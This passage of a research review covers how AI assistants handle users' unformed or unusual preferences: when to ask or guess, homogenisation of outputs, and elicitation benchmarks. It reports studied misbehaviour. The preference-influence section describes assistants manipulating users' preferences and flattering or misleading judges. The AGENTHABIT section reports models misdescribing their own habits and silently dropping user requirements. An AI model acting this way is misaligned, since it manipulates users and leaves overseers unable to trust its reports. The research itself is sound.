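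*Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) concerns people who haven't yet worked out what they want. Its term "Fantasia interaction" refers to a case where an assistant treats a request as complete and makes decisions the user hasn't reached. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood.

A user with a new interest in ships might make a vague request for a weekend in a port city, and this could go wrong in several ways. The assistant may book the weekend before she has thought about what interests her ("premature execution"). She may feel relieved to have a plan, although it does nothing for her interest in ships ("false satisfaction"). Or she may just swap one museum for another, because the first draft has narrowed the options she considers ("anchoring"). If many people accept similar drafts, their recorded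 choices will also look more alike than their wishes were.

Jo and colleagues attribute the problem to both users and developers. Users prefer quick results, know little about what an assistant could do for them, and find some wishes hard to put into words. Developers train models to produce a finished answer and provide a single text box, which invites one-shot requests. Clarifying questions don't solve the problem if they require answers the user hasn't formed yet. Personalisation has little information to draw on when the task is unfamiliar, which is when people are least sure what they want. Jo and colleagues propose that an assistant first work out how far the user has got in deciding what they want, leave open decisions to the user early on, and take over more of the work once the user's aims are concrete.

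They rely on studies of related behaviour and their own illustrations, which don't establish how common such failures are. Their remedy must also account for Saracay and colleagues' finding that examples help people form preferences. A draft itinerary is an example, and many people ask for one to find out what they dislike about it. Several contrasting drafts might help the user explore with less risk of anchoring her to one. The assistant would also have to infer from a short message how far along her thinking is, probably by relying on how most people approach such a task.

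### Earlier and later selves

The shipyard user can settle some doubts by trying things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of the durian, a pungent fruit. Tasting it for the first time teaches a person both what it is like and whether she likes it. A two-hour dock tour could do the same. Larger choices can't be tried out so easily, and they may change the person who has to judge the result.

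Suppose a woman is considering leaving an office job to train as a shipwright. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it and if it changes what the person cares about. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Someone who tries to decide whether to have such an experience by imagining her future life faces two obstacles. She can't know what that life will be like for her, even if other people describe what it was like for them, and she may end up judging it by preferences she doesn't have now.

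Several philosophers reply that reports from people who have had an experience can still be enough for someone else to choose it rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an imaginary box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can explain why, and it seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks because others enjoyed it isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like, and that a choice this personal should rest on her own valuation.

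Sarah Moss's argument, in the same encyclopedia entry, applies to atypical users. If half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, a woman can take 50 percent as her own chance of finding it so only if she can rule out belonging to a group with a different rate. If the kind of experience is new to her, she may not know which of her traits affect that chance.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher whom the entry discusses, proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the shipyard user now values office life at 6 out of 10 and life as a shipwright at 4. Of people like her who retrain, 80 percent come to value the new life at 9 and the rest at 3, an average of 7.8. If her present self has weight w and her future self has the remainder, retraining is worth

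4w + 7.8(1 − w)

This is more than 6 if w is below about 0.47. The decision therefore depends on how much her present self should count, which data cannot determine, and on an 80 percent figure taken from other people. Paul objects that the method treats her future self like a stranger whose interests she has to balance against her own. The method also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another.

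Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) argues that people change gradually rather than through one big decision. Thomason's review, also titled *Aspiration*, explains that in Callard's account, people become parents by imagining the role and spending time around children long before they decide. An aspirant acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, imperfect versions of reasons she hopes to grasp fully later. Someone learning to appreciate ships might visit a dock because she suspects ships are worth caring about, even though she doesn't yet care much about them.

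Helping such a person means following neither her present taste nor a forecast of her future taste. If she finds the first two docks dull, a recommender that learns from her reactions will stop suggesting docks, whereas a good teacher might suggest an easier one. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *become your future self*, Callard calls aspirants "characteristically needy people" because they can see that they don't grasp the value well enough. But someone who simply dislikes docks would also find them dull, so the assistant needs the aspirant to say that she is trying to learn.

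*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants seem to have only intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no desire for it. Many beginners enjoy something from the start, such as the noise of a yard or the smell of cut timber. When they do, an assistant can begin with what they already enjoy, and their present and future preferences need not conflict at first.

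### Assistants that can change the preferences they serve

Paul's future shipwright changes through her own choices, but an assistant can also change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might work better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

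In their model, each action of the assistant can alter both the world and the person's cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's score is the sum of the person's evaluations over all steps:

score = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

Here R_θ(step) is how a person in state θ would evaluate that step. The formula is incomplete until we choose which θ to use. Suppose Bob would rate seeing conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them once turns him into someone who rates them at +100. If we score each exposure using his state at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to show him the theories. If we use his original state throughout, the total is −300, and the best policy is not to show them.

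Serving the user's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the assistant starts, it will work to keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original wish will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

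They compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every objection she had earlier |
| The person at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind, or make her later self miserable |
| The person as she would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping her develop better preferences |
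| The person at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter her development | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Still allows quick manipulation, and makes the assistant less capable |
| One state that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every state she could reach, all of which must find the assistant no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

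Recommenders that maximise clicks over time resemble the first rule. Training on people's judgements of finished answers resembles the second, and a model trained this way can score higher by flattering or misleading the judge. Shortening the planning horizon removes some opportunities for influence, but clickbait works within a single step. In the port city, an assistant could raise the shipyard user's satisfaction by suggesting museums until she no longer missed the docks.

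The examples are deliberately simple and show that each rule can fail, not how often it does. They also assume the assistant knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so the failures don't come from uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues point out that their mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers in Bob's case would be the same if the assistant were introducing him to something worthwhile that he had wrongly dismissed.

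One response is to favour the later preference when the person has learned something. If the shipyard user loses interest because she discovers that the yard now only stores containers, her later preference is better informed, and the assistant should follow it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this approach when preferences change through learning or reasoning, but argues that it doesn't cover drift, deliberate self-change or transformation, where the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. If the assistant instead serves only her current preference, it is free to steer what she wants next.

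Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable, because even the wording of a question can shape the answer. They think developers should measure and limit it. In their view, a change in a person's values should be coherent, grounded in fact and free of manipulation. It should also leave the person more capable, and she should endorse it on reflection. Alice's case shows why endorsement can't be enough, since she endorses the result of the assistant's influence. The other conditions would have to rule out her case, and to apply them, a developer needs to know both how the assistant changed her mind and how she feels now.

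Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends and relatives through changes of mind all the time, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self's preferences should count.

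## Guessing versus asking, and who loses by each

An assistant that can't infer what a user wants from her record can ask her. But asking everyone takes time from users whose wishes it would have guessed correctly, while guessing saves those users time and gets everyone else's wishes wrong. Two mathematical models show when each approach is better and who loses by it. In one, the assistant decides how many questions to ask, and in the other, users decide how much to say.

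### One question for every user

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use a city itinerary as their first example. An itinerary has n details, each with two options, such as a museum or a shipyard on Saturday morning. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each user starts with her group's choice on every detail, then departs from it on each one independently with probability p. The assistant knows p and the sizes of the groups, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k details, receives true answers and guesses the rest. If it gets B of those guesses wrong, the user's utility is

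n − k − B

One question is therefore as bad for a user as one wrong detail. The assistant has to ask about details because it can't ask users directly which group they belong to. The groups may have no name that users would recognise, or a user may not want to say, for instance, that she is short of money.

To maximise average utility, the assistant works out which group is more likely and fills in every remaining detail with that group's choice. Suppose 90 percent of visitors belong to a museum group and 10 percent to a shipyard group, with p = 0.05 and three details to settle:

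| | Museum group | Shipyard group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 2.85 | 0.15 | 2.58 |
| One question | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |

If the assistant asks nothing, it chooses museums for all three details. On average, it gets 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 details wrong for museum users and 2.85 wrong for shipyard users. If it asks about one detail, it follows the answer on the other two. Each guess is then wrong if the user departs from her group on exactly one of the detail asked about and the detail guessed, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Utility is 3 − 1 − 2 × 0.095 = 1.81 for both groups.

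Asking the question leaves each shipyard user 1.66 better off and each museum user 1.04 worse off. Museum users outnumber shipyard users nine to one, so an assistant that maximises the average doesn't ask.

Longer itineraries make questions more worthwhile, because one answer helps with more guesses. If m is the minority's share of users, one question beats none when

n > (1 − 2p(1 − p)) / ((1 − 2p)(m − p))

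In the example the right-hand side is 20.1, so asking is better than guessing only when the itinerary has at least 21 details. If nobody departed from their group (p = 0), the condition would be n > 1/m. The assistant would then ask only if the itinerary had more than 10 details when the minority was 10 percent, or more than 100 when it was 1 percent.

When the minority's share is smaller than p, a single question is useless, for the same reason a single rare choice can look like a slip. With 1 percent of visitors in the shipyard group and p still at 0.05, the assistant would ignore a shipyard answer. It would need to ask two questions, which would be worthwhile only with at least 322 details.

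Extra questions can also hurt the minority. With 30 details and the original 10 percent minority, asking two questions gives the highest average utility. But the assistant treats a user who gives one museum answer and one shipyard answer as a museum lover. The second question therefore raises the museum group's utility from 26.2 to 26.5 but lowers the shipyard group's from 26.2 to 24.1.

All these thresholds depend heavily on the burden of answering a question. If that burden equals the value of 0.3 of a detail instead of a whole one, the threshold in the example drops from 21 details to 5. The model also gives every detail the same value, but the shipyard user may care more about seeing one shipyard than about everything else in her itinerary. A question about that detail could be worth asking even if the itinerary were short.

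### Objectives that weigh inequality

A designer may not want to maximise the average. Park, Donahue and Raghavan also consider a family of objectives that economists use to weigh inequality:

welfare = average of U^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here U is a user's utility and γ measures aversion to inequality. When γ is 0, welfare is the plain average. As γ rises, badly served users count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off matter. (At γ = 1, the formula is replaced by the average logarithm of utility.)

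With a high enough γ, the best output is a hedge. Suppose a weekend plan has two details, Saturday and Sunday. Ninety percent of visitors want museums on both days, and the rest want shipyards on both. Two days of museums give most visitors a utility of 2 and the others 0, while a hedge of one day each gives everyone 1. Two days of museums have the higher average utility, at 1.8 against 1, but the hedge has higher welfare once γ exceeds about 0.85.

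Surveys give a rough idea of what values people would accept, though none of those described here asked about itineraries. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK how much it matters to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The median answers fit a value of 0.48 in the same formula, which would favour two days of museums. Answers from people who found the task clear fit somewhat higher values. Studies that ask people to choose between societies with different income distributions find values from 1 to over 3, which would favour the hedge.

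Hedging also changes how the assistant uses answers. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the assistant has asked about four of an itinerary's ten details. The table shows how it would fill in the other six.

| Shipyard answers, out of four | Maximising the average | Protecting the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 shipyards | 5 shipyards, 1 museum |
| 3 | 6 shipyards | 4 shipyards, 2 museums |
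| 2 | 6 of either | 3 shipyards, 3 museums |
| 1 | 6 museums | 2 shipyards, 4 museums |
| 0 | 6 museums | 1 shipyard, 5 museums |

In the last column, the assistant minimises the chance of the worst outcome, a user who disagrees with every guess. The rarest users in this model are those whose tastes are split evenly between the two groups. The assistant therefore chooses its guesses so that only such a user could disagree with all of them. Every answer then changes the itinerary, whereas an assistant that maximises the average only needs to know which group the answers favour. The drawback is that a user who gives four shipyard answers still gets a museum.

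As concern for inequality (γ) increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall. With 25 details, equal groups and p = 0.1, it is 4 when γ is 2, 6 when γ is 5, and 2 when γ is 10. At first, extra questions protect people whom the assistant would otherwise put in the wrong group. At very high values of γ, the best number depends almost entirely on how many users end up with a utility of zero. A user gets zero if every guess about her is wrong, which is less likely when the assistant asks fewer questions and guesses more details. Asking about everything would leave all users with zero, because the questions would take away as much utility as the itinerary provides.

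The assistant's outputs also become more varied between the first two values of γ, then less varied at the third. An assistant designed to be fairer could therefore produce more uniform itineraries.

### A test on sushi rankings

Park, Donahue and Raghavan tested the idea on real tastes, using 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program asked about one kind at a time, in an order chosen to be as informative as possible, then guessed the most likely answer for the rest. Each question lowered the program's score by 0.3 times the value of a correct guess.

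The best number of questions was 4 when the aim was the highest average utility, 9 when γ was 5, and 10 when γ was 10. Unlike in the theory, it didn't fall again at high γ. The researchers attribute this to each question reducing utility by less. Even after ten questions, everyone still has a utility of 7 out of 10.

The two higher figures are hard to reconcile with the test as described. Everyone likes exactly two kinds, so nine answers already determine the tenth, and a tenth question only adds time. A program that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" ten times would be right about eight kinds for every user, giving everyone a utility of 8, which is higher than 7 and equal across users. The reported rise may come from the way the program filled in its guesses, which didn't take inequality into account. The values of 5 and 10 for γ are also well above most survey estimates. The finding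 that four questions are best for the average doesn't have these problems, but the test is weak evidence that fairness requires asking about nearly everything.

### When users decide how much to say

Users can also volunteer information. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models people who know what they want and can accept the default output, tell the assistant something about their preferences, or do the work themselves.

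Tastes are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, and the assistant shrinks each user's message towards m, as the travel site did with its readings. The weight on the message is again v/(v + s), where s is the variance of its noise. The difference is that the user now chooses s. A longer, more careful prompt has less noise but takes more effort. Her total loss is

expected squared error + λ × ½ ln(1 + v/s)

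The logarithm measures how much information the message carries, and λ is the effort needed to communicate each unit of it. A user who says nothing gets the default, m, without any effort. Conveying her taste exactly would take infinite effort. She can also work alone, which gives her exactly what she wants for a fixed amount of effort.

Suppose again that the average visitor wants 2 hours at the docks, with v = 1. Let λ be 1 and the cost of planning alone 1.2. The best choices are then:

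| Hours wanted | Best choice | Squared error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Accept the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.85 | Accept the default | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Tell the assistant a little | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Tell the assistant more | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 8 | Plan alone | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The people who end up furthest from what they wanted are only moderately unusual. Someone who wants 2.85 hours gets 2, because explaining herself would take more effort than the extra time is worth to her. Visitors with more common tastes lose less by saying nothing. Those with rarer tastes would lose so much that they speak up, and the rarest do the planning themselves. When λ is at least as large as v, a user accepts the default if her taste is within

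√(v/2 + λ/4)

of the average. Here that is about 0.87 hours, so 61 percent of visitors accept the default and get identical itineraries.

The total loss still rises with distance from the average. The shipyard user, who wants 8 hours, gets exactly the weekend she wants but loses the most in getting it. A company that measured only how well its outputs matched people's wishes would miss her loss, especially if she stopped using the assistant.

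### When the prior leaves out rare tastes

The assistant's prior may be narrower than the real range of tastes, for instance because developers filtered unusual material out of the training data. Castro and colleagues call this censoring bias. Suppose a visitor who wants 4 hours at the docks sends a message with a noise variance of 1. With the correct prior, the assistant gives her message a weight of one half, so her typical itinerary has 3 hours there. If the prior's variance is only 0.25, the weight falls to 0.2 and her typical itinerary has 2.4 hours. She then has to write a more precise message, accept less time there or plan the trip herself.

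Most other visitors lose nothing. Those who accept the default still get 2 hours, because the average hasn't changed. Someone close to the average who sends a message may even benefit, since the assistant discards more of the noise in that message. The harm falls almost entirely on people with rare tastes, so complaints and average ratings may not reveal it.

Castro and colleagues find that the opposite error, a prior somewhat wider than the real range of tastes, lowers the average loss if everyone uses the assistant and communicating takes enough effort. Their simulations suggest that this also holds when communicating takes less effort. People with common tastes mostly say nothing, so messages come mainly from unusual users. The assistant in the model treats each message as though it came from a randomly chosen user, so it interprets the message as closer to the average taste than it should.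 A wider prior compensates for this. An assistant that took a long, detailed prompt as a sign of an unusual user might not need the adjustment.

### Training on accepted defaults

What users produce with one assistant can become training data for the next. If everyone used the assistant and developers trained its successor only on the results, 61 percent of the new data in the dock example would be itineraries with exactly 2 hours at the docks, and most of the rest would be closer to 2 hours than the users wanted. The next assistant would start with a narrower prior and shift its interpretation of each message further towards the default. Some people who used to explain what they wanted would find it no longer worth the effort, which would make the following round of data even more uniform.

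Whether this ends in complete uniformity depends on the people with the rarest tastes. Castro and colleagues prove that if there is a limit to how far anyone's taste lies from the average, all output becomes identical after a finite number of rounds, for any fixed λ above zero. If tastes follow a normal distribution, output never becomes fully identical, because some people are always far enough from the default to state their preferences. The researchers believe the variance of output still shrinks towards zero in this case, but they have not proved it. Their proof that variety survives while everyone keeps using the assistant and λ stays fixed covers only the case where extreme tastes are so common that the variance of tastes is infinite.

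People who work without the assistant can stop the decline in the variance of output. If they lose only a finite amount by doing so, the variance never falls below some positive level. In simulations, the variance sometimes cycles. The assistant becomes too uniform for the most unusual users, so they leave. Their own work then enters the training data and makes the next assistant better at serving people like them. They return, and the variance starts to fall again.

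This is the reverse of Hashimoto and colleagues' model, where the departure of badly served users makes a system worse. The two models differ in what developers can see. A recommender gets no data from people who leave it, whereas Castro and colleagues assume that work done without the assistant also becomes training data. They acknowledge that developers may see only part of this work, which would speed up the loss of variety. The remedy also works only if unusual users can manage without the assistant. Arranging a visit to a working shipyard may take more skill than planning a day of museums, and someone who has relied on assistants for years may have lost some of that skill.

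Developers can also add human-made material to each round of training. In one simulation, material from the most unusual 1 percent of people kept the variance of output at 0.57, compared with 1 for people's real tastes. Material from the half of the population closest to the average kept it at only 0.05, because it mostly repeated what the assistant already produced. Making it easier for users to say what they want also helps, but it has to happen quickly. Once every output is the same, the assistant's prior is a single point, and nothing users say changes what it produces.

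### What people do with a default

Both models assume that people say less than they want because saying it takes effort. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied graduate students who each used Lovable, a tool that builds websites from plain-language descriptions, to make a site for a different business. The students knew they would be graded partly on originality. Nine of them recorded their screens and thought aloud. In eight rounds of prompting where the researchers could compare speech with typing, the students voiced 38 wishes and typed 27. One wish they didn't type was for the site to use no AI-generated images. In 14 of 54 rounds, the students moved on without commenting aloud on the result.

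One way of grouping the 73 finished sites put 64 of them into six visual styles, though other settings gave three to twelve styles. Boussioux and colleagues had no comparable sites made without the tool, so the study doesn't show that Lovable's defaults caused the resemblance. It does suggest that people's prompts omit some of what they want. Some students may have left these wishes out to save effort, as assumed in the model, but others may have forgotten them. A question from the assistant would help people who forget, but making it easier to type might not.

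A controlled experiment provides better evidence that defaults change what people produce. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote short essays, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. For essays about favourite foods and festivals, the model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. With suggestions, the Indian participants' essays became more like the Americans'.

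Indian participants also gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, as one would expect of people further from the default. But they accepted more suggestions, and the two groups saved similar amounts of time overall. Indian participants changed at least one suggestion in 63.5 percent of essays, compared with 59.4 percent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues report this difference as significant, but each figure varied by four or five points when they resampled the data, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment compared countries, so it does not show how far any individual's taste was from the default.

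How hard it is to communicate a preference also depends on the person and the method. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their attitude to risk to an AI agent either by writing instructions or through their past choices. About half did better with choices, a quarter did better with instructions, and the rest did equally well with both. An assistant that only accepts written prompts may therefore be hard to use for someone whose choices show her preferences clearly.

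Instead of guessing or asking, an assistant can also present several options. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can guess what the customer wants, ask, or list everything, which is reliable but slow. An assistant could similarly offer a museum weekend and a shipyard weekend side by side, which gives the user more to read but doesn't require them to answer a question first.

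### Where the two models differ

| | Park, Donahue and Raghavan | Castro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much is communicated | The assistant, before it knows the user's group | Each user, according to her own taste |
| What the assistant knows | The sizes of both groups and how often users depart from them | The distribution of tastes, though its prior may also be wrong |
| What the user knows | Her preference on any detail the assistant asks about | Her own taste and the assistant's prior |
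| Alternative to using the assistant | None | Working alone |

The result depends heavily on whether the assistant or the user decides if the user gives more detail. In the three-detail example, asking everyone one question lowered average utility from 2.58 to 1.81. If shipyard lovers instead volunteer one detail and museum lovers say nothing, the museum group keeps its 2.85, the shipyard group gets 1.81, and the average rises to 2.75, better than under either of the assistant's policies.

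This works only if the user knows that she needs to speak up. Castro and colleagues assume that she knows what the assistant would do by default. But the shipyard user might reasonably expect an itinerary for a port city to include the port, and so say nothing. A user who doesn't yet know what she wants can't volunteer it either. Questions are more useful for such people, provided they can answer them.

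A wrong prior affects the two models differently. In the three-detail example, asking one question gives both groups 1.81, whatever their sizes. Suppose the assistant believes that 90 percent of its users want museums, but the true share is 60 percent. Not asking then averages 1.77, slightly worse than asking. Asking therefore protects against being wrong about the population, but an assistant that trusts its prior has no reason to ask. Asking also doesn't help if the assistant believes that shipyard lovers are rarer than p, because it would ignore their answer. And a question that offers only museums or shipyards would not reveal that someone has come to record the sound of hulls.

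In Castro and colleagues' model, people further from the default still lose more when the assistant's prior is wrong, but the wrong prior changes who those people are. If the default shifts from 2 hours at the docks to 1, someone who wants 1 hour no longer has to explain herself, and her loss falls from 0.85 to zero. The loss of someone who wants the average 2 hours rises from zero to 0.85. When the shift is small, these gains and losses nearly cancel out, so average satisfaction hardly changes even though everyone who accepts the default gets a different itinerary. A wrong prior does less damage when communication is easy, because more people then find it worth correcting the assistant. It does the most damage when explaining oneself and working alone are both hard, since nearly everyone then accepts whatever the assistant offers.

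## How well current assistants find out what a user wants

The two models of guessing and asking assume that an assistant can ask a useful question and act on the answer. Since 2025 researchers have tested both abilities, mostly by having one language model question another that plays a user with hidden preferences. They use the term "elicitation" for finding out a preference by asking, or by offering choices designed to reveal it.

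### Users with hidden preferences

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played users who each asked a question but left one to three preferences unstated. One user, for example, asked for restaurants in Mumbai but didn't mention avoiding spicy food. The assistant could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns, and drafted an answer after each turn. A second copy of GPT-4o judged the drafts and counted a success once a draft satisfied every preference.

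The four assistants were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small open models, all far weaker than today's best. When users had three hidden preferences, the assistants satisfied about 90 percent of those who asked about medical care but only 20 to 50 percent of shoppers. Tsaknakis and colleagues give the overall range as 32 to 98 percent, but the worst shopping results were below 32 percent.

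Success also depended on the order of the questions. In the Mumbai case, GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then about fine or casual dining, then about diet, and so learned about the spicy food on its third question. Qwen2.5 7B asked about Indian regions, the dishes of one region and local festivals before asking about diet on its fifth question. An assistant that asks the shipyard user which museums she likes, and then which period of art, makes the same mistake, because each question assumes the typical goal and refines it.

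These users were passive, meaning they answered truthfully and volunteered nothing. In another test, on article summaries, the assistant showed a draft with each question, and an "active" user could comment on the draft instead of answering.

| Texts | Assistant | Success with passive users | Success with active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News | GPT-4o mini | 80% | 100% |
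| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 96% |
| Patents | GPT-4o mini | 64% | 100% |

Even these models could usually satisfy a preference once the user had stated it. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider active users unrealistic, because people rarely keep up that much effort or know their own preferences so well. The comparison also changed two things at once: active users volunteered more, and they had a draft to react to, which shows a user what the assistant has assumed.

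### Questions that make answers worse

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, checked whether asking does any good at all. They took problems from ten existing tests of mathematics, science and social reasoning, and gave each problem to simulated people who wanted different explanations. One person with a medical question might want plain language and reassurance, and another might want precise terms. Each of 21 models answered under three conditions: with no information about the person, after a conversation of up to five turns, and with the person's preferences supplied. Language models graded how well each explanation fit the person, and the researchers calculated

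score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit without asking) / (fit with preferences supplied − fit without asking)

If a model's explanations rate 3 out of 5 when it asks nothing, 4 when it is given the user's preferences and 3.2 after it asks about them in conversation, its score is 20. A negative score means the model would have done better not to ask.

Of the 210 combinations of model and test, 61 had negative scores, and the highest score was 40. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and more questions were associated with better results. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics and science. Li and colleagues suggest that models often changed parts of an answer that already suited the person.

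Personalising also made the answers less correct. Accuracy averaged 65.2 percent without preferences, 61.8 percent with preferences supplied and 60.1 percent after a conversation. Bad questions can't explain the first drop, because models that received the preferences asked no questions. All the preferences concerned how to explain something, so the study is weaker evidence about people like the shipyard user, who wants different content.

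### Requests that start out vague

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested newer models on users who start with only a rough idea of what they want. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions in which some relevant facts are hidden.) A simulated shopper might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the right product is a toy excavator, and the shopper's wish becomes more definite during the conversation. The assistant has up to 15 turns and decides when to stop talking and start work. The researchers have it rank 15 candidates, only one of which is right, so a random guess would succeed 6.7 percent of the time.

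| Task | Average of 14 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22% | Qwen3.5-35B, 54% |
| Professional work | 28% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40% |
| Command-line programming | 32% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61% |

All 14 models scored between 81 and 88 percent on the shopping task when the request was complete, so their ability to do the task was not the obstacle. Each model also stopped asking questions at about the same point, whatever the task. GPT-5.4 started work after one or two turns. Qwen3.5-9B started after six to nine, but still found the right product only 16 percent of the time. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) also describes the tendency to answer at once instead of asking.

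Dai and colleagues then had 50 people take the assistant's place in a test with five products and simulated shoppers who started with a clearer idea of what they wanted. People found the right product 48 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best model and about 25 percent for the median one. When the models read the people's conversations instead of their own, the median rose to 49.5 percent. The models could work out what a shopper wanted when given good answers, but their own questions had not elicited those answers.

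People's lead over the best model is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. People also scored lower than all 14 models on a second measure, which gives credit for ranking the right product near the top and deducts a little for each turn. Results depended heavily on the product. Half of the models found the right dog treats in every run, but 13 of the 14 never found the right travel mug. People found the right dog treats 67 percent of the time and the right mug 18 percent of the time.

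Reinforcement learning on the shopping task raised Qwen3.5-9B's success with vague shoppers from 15 to 24 percent and cut the share of runs in which it was both confident and wrong from 53 to 19 percent. The drop in confident errors may matter more for unusual users, because an assistant can use low confidence as a signal to check what the user wants.

### Are simulated users too typical?

A language model that plays a user has to invent whatever its script leaves out, and it will probably invent something typical. The Mumbai user's scripted preference was to avoid spicy food, but when GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, the simulated user added that it liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food. The digital-twin studies found that models imitating real people vary less than those people do. If a simulated user and an assistant make the same assumptions about what people typically want, the benchmarks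 will understate how often the assistant guesses wrong about real people.

Dai and colleagues partly guarded against this by having a model rank the candidates for the professional and programming tasks before any conversation. The model ranked the right candidate first in 3 and 7 percent of cases respectively, no better than chance, so guessing what people usually want gave an assistant no advantage.

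They also compared simulated shoppers with real ones. Each real shopper thought of a product they had already bought on Amazon and talked to one of three assistants. The assistants found the right product for 41 percent of real shoppers and 42 percent of simulated ones. The similar rates suggest that the simulation is realistic on average, but the shoppers knew exactly what they wanted, and 25 people per assistant are too few for separate results on those with rare tastes.

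Other features of the simulations also bias the scores. Passive users make the tests harder by withholding things that a real person might mention unprompted, but they also make them easier by answering truthfully and never losing patience. When Dai and colleagues let simulated shoppers know from the start everything they wanted, all three assistants scored higher on the measure that combines ranking and speed. The absolute percentages therefore depend on how the researchers build the user. None of these three benchmarks compares success on common and rare preferences, which would make the objection easier to settle.

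### Assumptions the user never sees

An assistant that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it has assumed. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. A language model labelled how each assistant behaved, and its labels matched the majority human label in 84 percent of the cases checked.

When a task lacked information, an assistant could ask and wait, ask while giving a provisional answer, state its assumptions, treat a guess as fact, or silently leave out part of the answer. On average, 14 of the models stated their assumptions without asking in 35.5 percent of cases; the remaining cases include some where the assistant asked. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often filled gaps without asking or telling the user.

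Models described their own habits inaccurately. In a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, they chose "states assumptions" in 62 percent of responses. In 91 percent of responses, they also said they ask questions both before and after their first answer, but they did so in only 16 percent of runs.

Song and colleagues describe a traveller who relies on public transport and books a room before discovering that the itinerary requires a car. The shipyard user has a similar problem. In the earlier model where users decide how much to say, speaking up worked only for users who knew the default would not suit them. An assistant can give her that knowledge by saying, for example, "I have assumed you want the main sights."

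A sentence stating the assistant's assumption burdens other users very little. In the earlier three-detail itinerary, average utility was 2.58 when the assistant guessed and 2.75 when shipyard lovers spoke up unprompted. If the sentence prompts them to speak up, it raises the average as long as reading it lowers each visitor's utility by less than about 0.17, where one wrong detail lowers it by 1.

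However, the assistant has to state the assumption that matters. Saying that it assumed a moderate budget doesn't help the user interested in shipyards. An assistant trained on thousands of museum itineraries may treat museums as part of what "a weekend in a port city" means, and so not list them as an assumption.

Assistants can also drop a requirement without telling the user. When a user's requirements conflicted, the models explained the conflict and offered an alternative in 43 percent of cases. Qwen and especially Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. If no yard is open at the weekend, an assistant might suggest a maritime museum to the shipyard user without explaining why.

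### When to follow an instruction

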